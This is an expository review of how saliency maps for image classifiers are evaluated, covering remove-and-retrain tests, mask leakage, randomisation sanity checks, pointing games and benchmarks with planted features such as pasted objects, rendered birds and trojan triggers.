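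When a classifier fails on a picture with missing pixels, it may have lost evidence, or the picture may simply be unlike anything in its training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes by training a new classifier on the damaged pictures. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test picture.
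2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each picture, between 10 and 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

The retrained network has seen damaged pictures throughout its training, so they are no longer unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect of this by replacing randomly chosen pixels in ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on the complete pictures. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced, but a network trained on such pictures still reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

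"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 ways of making saliency maps on three datasets, training 1,350 networks on images with pixels removed. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backprop did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. Only two SmoothGrad variants clearly beat the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the maps for noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

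These results are less damaging to the basic methods than they look, because ROAR never tests the classifier that the maps explain. In the polar bear example, a faithful map marks the snow. If we erase the snow from every picture and train a new network, it will learn to recognise the bear and may well be as accurate as the original. ROAR would then give the faithful map the lowest possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model and that redundant evidence can keep accuracy from falling. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model as well.

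Hooker and colleagues showed that deletion tests can give very different results with and without retraining. They made a dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the uninformative inputs first, which was meant to be the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone. They conclude that only the retrained curve is right.

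However, each of the 16 inputs also contains some amount of a shared random disturbance, typically about ten times as strong as the signal. A model fitted to all the inputs has to subtract this disturbance, and uses the 12 uninformative inputs to do it. Overwriting those 12 stops the disturbance from cancelling, so the predictions fail. The curve without retraining correctly shows that the original model relied on those inputs. A retrained model doesn't need them, because it can cancel the disturbance using only the other four. So ROAR measures which inputs a model can't do without, even after retraining, rather than which inputs a given model uses.

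### When the shape of the mask gives away the class

Retraining creates another problem because the classifier can learn to recover the class from the shape of the removed region, much as a predictor can learn a masker's code. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues trained a network only on masks from CIFAR-10, which showed whether each pixel was marked but not its colour. The masks from one method were enough for almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images.

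Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let $y$ be the label, $m$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after the marked pixels have been replaced. What a retrained network can learn about the label splits into three terms:

$$I(x'; y) = \underbrace{I(x'; y \mid m)}_{\text{remaining pixels}} + \underbrace{I(y; m)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(y; m \mid x')}_{\text{mask, but not visible in } x'}$$

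A fair test would measure only the first term. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, which takes one bit, and a perfect map marks the whole object. Removing the object leaves only empty background.

| | Grey replacement | Undetectable replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 |
| Mask, but not visible in the picture | 0 | 1 |
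| Total available to the new network | 1 | 0 |

If the removed pixels are filled with grey, the retrained network classifies every image correctly by whether the grey patch is on the left or the right, so the perfect map appears worthless. An undetectable replacement removes this cue, so the network can only guess and the map correctly receives a high score.

The leak has the opposite effect when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. High accuracy then counts in a map's favour, so a mask that reveals the class makes the map look better. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one combined with SmoothGrad did worst when the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels first and best when they began with the lowest-ranked.

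Rong and colleagues address this by filling in the removed pixels so that they are hard to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't recognise the exact averages. The table shows how closely the rankings of eight saliency methods agreed across different versions of the test, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

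| Versions compared | Average colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked or lowest-ranked first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-ranked or lowest-ranked first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, highest-ranked first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, lowest-ranked first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", omits retraining because it hardly changed the rankings of saliency methods once the removed pixels were filled in by interpolation. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Omitting retraining also means that the maps are again tested on the classifier they explain, which may be a greater benefit than the speed.

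Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage caused much of the earlier disagreement, but the second row of the table makes it doubtful that this is the full explanation. Without retraining, the networks could not learn what the removed areas indicated. Yet the two removal orders disagreed just as completely when those areas were filled with the average colour, and interpolation improved agreement almost as much. Interpolated images also look more natural, which probably accounts for a good part of the improvement. All eight methods were variants of integrated gradients or one other technique, so agreement could be lower among more varied methods.

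### Disagreement between the tests

In Zhang and McMillan's results for ResNet-50, the order of the methods by deletion score is almost the reverse of their order by insertion score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that sharp maps do well on deletion because the test quickly removes the few decisive pixels they highlight. More spread-out maps do well on insertion because each step restores additional useful pixels to an image that starts with almost no information. In the paper's experiments, changing the coarseness of the same method's maps improved one score and worsened the other. The paper recommends deletion because the first and most influential images in that test are still close to the original.

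The trade-off can be avoided. With the looser version of ClipGrad, Zhang and McMillan's masks scored 0.093 for deletion and 0.626 for insertion on the same network. Among the established methods in the table, only integrated gradients did better on either test, and only on deletion. A method that does well on both tests is more convincing than one that leads on a single test, but the two tests could share faults, such as sensitivity to artefacts.

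Adding more tests has not produced a consensus. A 2025 survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, finds that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion usually rank methods differently. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced conflicting results about which method is most faithful. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which methods that did well on deletion did poorly on insertion, and vice versa.

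Some of the disagreement comes from biases towards a certain kind of map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD both persistently favour blurry maps, plausibly because removing pixels according to a blurry map takes out whole areas, while a scattered map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can recover much of the missing information. For some measures, the bias is so strong that a useless map can get the best score. One common measure multiplies the picture by the map and records how far the classifier's confidence drops. A uniformly bright map leaves the picture unchanged, so confidence does not drop. The 2025 survey describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outperformed leading methods on existing measures.

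### Random maps, central blobs and other pictures' maps

A map's score is easier to interpret next to the score of an uninformative map, such as a random order. The gap between the two differed greatly in two recent applied papers, each with 200 test images. For a network that recognises hand signs, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports an insertion score of 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for a random order, with deletion scores of 0.081 and 0.211 respectively. For a network that identifies plant diseases, *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925 for two kinds of class-activation map, and 0.902 for a random order.

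Leaves fill most of the frame in the plant pictures, so any order of pixels would have scored nearly as well. A score of 0.932 is therefore not necessarily a better result than 0.888. *AgroVisNet* concludes that the highlighted region is sufficient for the decision. That region may be sufficient, but so are many others, and the small lead over a random order is weak evidence of which one the network used.

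A random order is also a weak baseline. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a central blob matched the insertion score of their default optimised masks. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that applied papers typically show a few maps as illustrations, from which readers can't tell whether a map is informative or just reflects a general preference for certain positions.

A stricter control is to use the method's own maps for other pictures. At a 2021 workshop, Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues, in *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, proposed grading a map by how much it improves on them:

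$$\Delta(x) = q\big(x, s(x)\big) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} q\big(x, s(x_k)\big)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the map for picture $x$, the $x_k$ are five other pictures chosen at random, and $q(x, s)$ is the quality of map $s$ for picture $x$. A central blob scores exactly zero because it is the same for every picture, and random maps score zero on average.

The DeepMaps study measured a saliency map's quality by the share of pixels that had to be removed, in the map's order, before the network's classification changed. On 5,000 ImageNet images, this share was about 20% for a random order, about 12 to 14% for Grad-CAM and gradient maps, and about 10% for DeepMaps, the study's own method and the best of those tested. By this measure, the established methods performed similarly, and none was dramatically better than chance.

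Gradient maps and DeepMaps differed more clearly when each picture's own map was compared with maps from other pictures. With gradient maps, removing pixels in the order given by the picture's own map changed the classifier's answer after about 10 percentage points fewer pixels than using another picture's map. With DeepMaps, the difference was almost 20 points. A DeepMaps map from the wrong picture therefore required removing nearly 30% of the pixels, more than a random order did. The comparison with random removal had probably made good maps look mediocre because scattered holes do damage wherever they fall, as in Hsieh and colleagues' tests.

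Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues consider the control less informative when one removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. With DeepMaps, about 60% of the picture could be removed this way before the classifier's answer changed. When so much of a picture is unimportant, the low-ranked areas of two maps overlap heavily, so even another picture's map can do fairly well.

### Testing without leaks or unfamiliar pictures

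ROAR makes the damaged pictures familiar but lets the new network learn from the shape of the mask. Deletion without retraining can't teach a network that shape, but the pictures are unfamiliar. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, try to avoid both problems:

1. Take a copy of the classifier and continue its training on pictures with random pixels missing, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of the picture.
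2. For each saliency map, mark the top-ranked pixels.
3. Remove a random selection of the marked pixels, never more than the share $\beta$ of the whole picture.
4. Record how far the copy's accuracy falls.
5. Do the same with the unmarked pixels, whose removal should do little harm.

If a map marks 20% of a picture and $\beta$ is 10%, the test removes at most half of the marked pixels. This limit keeps the test pictures similar to the ones the copy trained on. The copy has trained only on pictures with random holes, so it could not have learned to associate the shape of a map with a class. The same copy can be used for every saliency method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

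To check whether the test gives correct rankings, Zheng and colleagues took maps from an established method and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of each map with noise. More noise should mean a worse map, so the correct order of the six versions is known in advance. The table shows how well each test recovered this order when it removed the highest-ranked pixels first. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse.

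| Maps and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR both scored noisy versions of Grad-CAM's maps higher than the originals, and ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order. Noise breaks up Grad-CAM's compact areas into scattered pixels, so these scores probably depended more on the form of the map than on its content. All four tests recovered the correct order when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, which suggests that this direction is safer for ordinary use.

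The fourth column uses random partial removal with the original classifier and no further training. It did as well as F-Fidelity in three of the four cases, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing fewer pixels at random. This helps anyone who wants to test the original classifier and not a copy. The extra training made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, and even then F-Fidelity didn't recover the full order.

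Zheng and colleagues also show that the test can be used to estimate how many pixels matter. They prove this for an idealised classifier for which pixels fall into tiers of importance, with a map that ranks the tiers correctly. As the marked region grows, the drop in accuracy increases until the region contains the whole top tier. The drop eventually shrinks as the random selection includes a larger share of less important pixels. The size at which the drop stops growing therefore estimates how large the explanation should be.

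Adding noise gives a correct order only if the original map was better than noise, an assumption the experiment does not test. All six versions also come from the same method, so a test that ranks them correctly can detect damage to a map but could still incorrectly rank two undamaged maps from different methods, which is the comparison most papers make.

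## Tests on models whose reasoning is known or destroyed

Nobody knows exactly what a network used to classify an ordinary photograph, so there is no correct map to compare a saliency map with. Researchers can instead destroy what the network has learned and check whether the saliency map changes, or build the training data around a known feature and check whether the map highlights it.

### Randomising the network

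Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of the first kind. For the parameter test, they computed a map for a trained network, replaced weights with random ones, and computed the map again for the same picture. They randomised the weights in two ways:

- in a cascade, starting with the last layer and adding one layer or block at a time until the whole network was random;
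- independently, with one layer random and all the others intact.

The label test uses a second network, trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess the labels of new pictures. If a method produces the same maps for it as for a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't show how the pictures relate to their labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop hardly changed in the parameter test, even when every weight was random. It is a gradient map that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, failed too. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced very similar images.

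The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of a network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the sign of each score, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included it. The likely reason is that the method multiplies its scores by the pixel values. In a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are. Random weights change the signs along the strokes, but the digit stays visible. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a rank correlation near zero once the last layer was random, and notes that results depend on the randomisation technique.

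### Objections to the randomisation tests

One common measure of how alike two maps look is structural similarity. For patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, it is the product of two factors. The first compares the patches' average scores, and the second compares their patterns:

$$\text{second factor} = \frac{2\operatorname{cov}(A,B) + C}{\operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(B) + C}$$

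where $\operatorname{cov}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\operatorname{var}$ the variance of each, and $C$ a constant. A low similarity counts as a pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the second factor very small. A method that ignored the network and drew random numbers would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradient maps resemble noise, so they may owe part of their success to this.

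Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top. A partly randomised network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers and $g$ is the random layers above them. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map should leave the pixel dark both before and after randomisation. When they randomised the layers above the twelfth in a standard network, the maps still marked the outline of a fish and left the surface of a lake dark.

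This argument explains why a good map might change only partly while some layers remain intact, but it doesn't justify a map staying the same when the whole network is random, as Guided Backprop's did.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suggest that similar maps for a trained network and a random one may both be correct when the images are handwritten digits. Such a picture contains nothing but the digit, so both networks may respond to it. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this test, marking the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

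Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. It is also easy to modify a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the labels to set some pixels' scores to zero, and this small change was enough for two existing methods to pass.

Researchers still use the test, though with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. It randomised the last three layers of VGG16, and some maps from its SplitLRP method kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Some similarity is expected because the convolutional layers were intact. But the last three layers combine the evidence into scores for the labels, so a ranking that doesn't depend on them can't explain why the network preferred one label to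 another. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised layers in cascades from the top and from the bottom, and also one at a time. Its maps, which come from random masks, lost their structure after the first step in both cascades.

### Optimised masks under randomisation

Optimised masks generally pass the randomisation test. Fong and colleagues randomised VGG16 from the last layer to the first and found that their masks changed significantly, but they show this with example images, not scores. Phang and colleagues report that the maps from their trained masker became less similar as they randomised more layers. This change is unsurprising, because the masker takes the classifier's internal grids as input, and randomising the classifier makes those grids unlike anything the masker was trained on.

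Trędowicz and colleagues give the clearest figures. They optimised SEAMS masks on 100 ImageNet pictures for a trained network and for a copy with every parameter randomised. The two sets had a correlation of 0.278 and overlapped in only 4.2% of their combined area. Randomising every parameter at once avoids the problem of intact lower layers. However, in a separate experiment, masks for two different trained networks had a correlation of only about 0.3. By this rough comparison, a trained network's mask is hardly more similar to another trained network's mask than to a random network's.

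Passing the weight-randomisation test is a weak requirement for optimised masks, because the optimiser uses the classifier at every step and the mask can hardly be independent of the weights. A mask that exploits a quirk of the classifier may depend on the exact weights even more than a faithful mask does. The mask that made a classifier label a picture of a bird as a frog would almost certainly change if the weights were random, and so would pass. The test detects methods that ignore the network, so it can miss the main danger with optimised masks, which is that they exploit the classifier's quirks.

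### The pointing game and object outlines

The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel of a label's map lies inside an object with that label, and a miss otherwise. The result is the share of hits. These are Fong and colleagues' results for VGG16 on two datasets of photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO, where the difficult pictures are a separately defined subset:

| Map | VOC, all pictures | VOC, difficult pictures | COCO, all pictures |
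|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the picture | 69.6% | 42.4% | 27.8% |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 56.9% | 37.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% | 54.2% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 75.1% | 50.8% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 76.1% | 51.5% |

Always pointing at the centre scores almost 70% on the first dataset, so a high score means little unless it is compared with this baseline. Extremal perturbations needed extra processing, because a mask of zeros and ones has no single highest pixel. Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum, which tends to move the peak towards the middle of the marked region. Fong and Vedaldi's older masks were not competitive.

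Other measures use the whole outline of the object. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026) uses two of them alongside the pointing game. The first measures how much the top $K$ pixels overlap with the object. The second is the share of the map's top $N$ pixels that fall inside the object, where $N$ is the number of pixels the object covers. If an object covers 1,000 pixels and 700 of the map's top 1,000 are inside it, the score is 0.7.

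All these measures test plausibility unless we know that the network uses the object. If a polar bear classifier detects only snow, a faithful map would miss the bear every time. An unfaithful map can also score a hit, for example by pointing to a dog's paw when the network recognises dogs by their ears.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM to control how much an object matters. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 pictures for each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

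They checked that the networks had learned what they intended. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, no better than guessing, but slightly raised the scene network's, from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. A map should therefore give the object a much higher score for the first network than for the second. If $G$ is a map's average score inside the object's outline, the contrast is

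$$\text{contrast} = G(\text{object network}) - G(\text{scene network})$$

This comparison doesn't require knowing exactly how important the object is to either network. Yang and Kim also varied the object's importance gradually, by changing how many of the ten kinds of scene contained it during training. When only the bamboo forests had a dog in them, removing the dog from test pictures cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene had one, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed the decline in its importance, while Guided Backprop's hardly changed.

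Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods. Plain gradient maps had low contrast but did well on two measures of false alarms, so the ranking depended on the measure. For one of the false-alarm measures, Yang and Kim optimised a dog-like patch that barely changed the network's output. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients scored the patch much higher than the region it covered, in more than 80% of pictures.

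Yang and Kim count this as an error, but an unchanged output doesn't prove that the network ignored the patch. Some of its pixels might add 2 to a label's score while others subtract 2. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so a faithful map could still highlight the patch. The contrast between two networks trained for different tasks is better evidence.

### Birds with removable parts

The known feature in BAM is a whole object, whereas *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) divides the object into parts. The dataset contains rendered pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software can redraw any bird without one of these parts, so the test needs no grey or blurred patches. Many of the training pictures also lack randomly chosen parts, so a test picture of a bird without a beak resembles pictures the networks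 were trained on.

Removing one part at a time and recording how far the species' score falls gives an estimate of each part's importance. The ranking score compares this with the map:

$$\text{ranking score} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\bar\rho$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the two sets of importances. A score of 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. A second test keeps only the parts that the map marks as important and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The table gives the results for VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, in that order.

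| Map | Ranking score | Prediction kept |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.56 / 0.79 | 73% / 75% / 71% |
| LIME | not applicable | 88% / 94% / 96% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.59 / 0.65 | 92% / 94% / 86% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.55 / 0.70 | 97% / 74% / 67% |

RISE and LIME, which hide random parts of the picture, are the methods in the comparison most similar to optimised masks. The methods often found enough parts to keep the prediction but ranked them poorly. Even the best ranking score, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues consider this either a weakness of all the methods they tested or a sign that one number per region is too simple to describe the network.

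The paper acknowledges that the estimated importances are also a simplification, because removing one part at a time treats the parts as independent. With only 50 species among 2,592 possible combinations of parts, a few parts will often be enough to identify a bird. If the tail alone and the wings alone each identify it, removing either may change the classifier's score very little, and both will seem unimportant. An optimised mask that kept only the tail would correctly show a sufficient region but get a poor ranking score.

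*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026) introduces a simpler benchmark, which places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Many of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for blurry maps. The backgrounds contain no information about the label, so an accurate network has to use the shape, though not necessarily all of it. A single corner may be enough to rule out a circle, and a faithful map that marked only the corner would lose points.

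### Hidden triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in a network that otherwise works normally. A trojan is a fault that makes the network give a wrong label when a certain trigger appears. They put a small picture, such as a smiley, on one in every 3,000 training images and gave those images a wrong label. After training, the network gave the label "bullfrog" to 95.8% of images with the smiley.

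They then tested 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing such patches, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. Each method's score was the correlation between its map and the true position of the patch. An edge detector was the baseline.

Only occlusion, which hides one patch of the picture at a time, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods beat it modestly on average. The remaining ten didn't, even though the image contained the trigger. Of the six that did, five change the input, as optimised masks do, and one uses gradients. This is encouraging for optimised masks, but it doesn't show how well they would score.

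Maps that fill the whole square, as occlusion maps tend to, score higher on this measure. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels in pictures of 224 by 224, or about 8% of the area. If the network recognised the smiley from a quarter of the patch, a map marking exactly that quarter would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the full square. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect what the network had learned about the trigger rather than a fault in the map.

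### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers know what the map should show, but someone checking a real network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class, and sound if, for every cue, fewer than 10% did.

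The table gives results for the hospital tag on X-rays of hands. All values are structural similarities, where 1 means identical.

| Map | Faulty network, tag visible: match with the tag | Sound network, tag visible: match with the tag | No tag: similarity of the two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
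| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag whether the network relies on it or ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

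*Feature salience* (February 2026) supports the finding about false alarms. It compares networks trained with a watermark linked to the label, a balanced watermark, or no watermark, and makes the same comparison for differences in brightness. According to its full title, the explanations are driven by how much a feature stands out, not how informative it is for the task.

The last column of the table covers users who have only pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat high similarity as a failure, because the faulty network's maps then look normal. Low similarity isn't necessarily a success, because retraining a sound network with another random seed can also change its gradient maps considerably, as Black and colleagues found. A user with only one network also has nothing to compare its maps with.

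Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for SmoothGrad maps and for predictions without an explanation:

| | Sound network | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about possible cues, SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 |
| Not told, no explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Told about possible cues, SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 |
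| Told, no explanation | 3 | 4 |

Maps made people who didn't know about the cues somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the possible cues and used a concept method, which measures how strongly a network responds to features the user names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. The two positions are compatible if success depends on the cue and the method. A visible cue in a fixed place is much easier to notice than a blur, and people who saw maps did learn that a classifier relied on the background behind wolves and huskies. A map can also mark a cue only in pictures that contain it, so the user must have such pictures.

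### How far planted features resemble real ones

None of these four studies (BAM, FunnyBirds, the hidden triggers and the unknown cues) tested optimised masks, and a good score on such tests would not necessarily carry over to ordinary classifiers. A smiley that appears with one wrong label is a simple, strong cue, while an ordinary classifier may recognise a dog from many weak cues that can partly substitute for one another. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that triggers may be much easier to find than real faults. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too, which is a good reason to take failures seriously if the expected answer was correct.

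That condition isn't guaranteed, because a network can use a planted feature in a way its designers didn't intend. For the classifier trained on cars with a white square in the corner, a missing square probably counted against "car". If a benchmark were designed on the assumption that the map should mark the car, highlighting in the empty corner would be scored as an error. Removing the feature and measuring the effect, as Yang and Kim did, confirms that a network depends on it, but doesn't show which of its pixels matter or whether its absence matters too.

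Casper and colleagues also relabelled photographs that already contained a certain object, so that the network would learn, for example, to classify images containing a fork as "cicada". These triggers are closer to the associations that networks learn from ordinary data, but they worked only 31 to 43% of the time, compared with 92 to 98% for the patches. The comparison of the 16 attribution methods used only the patches.
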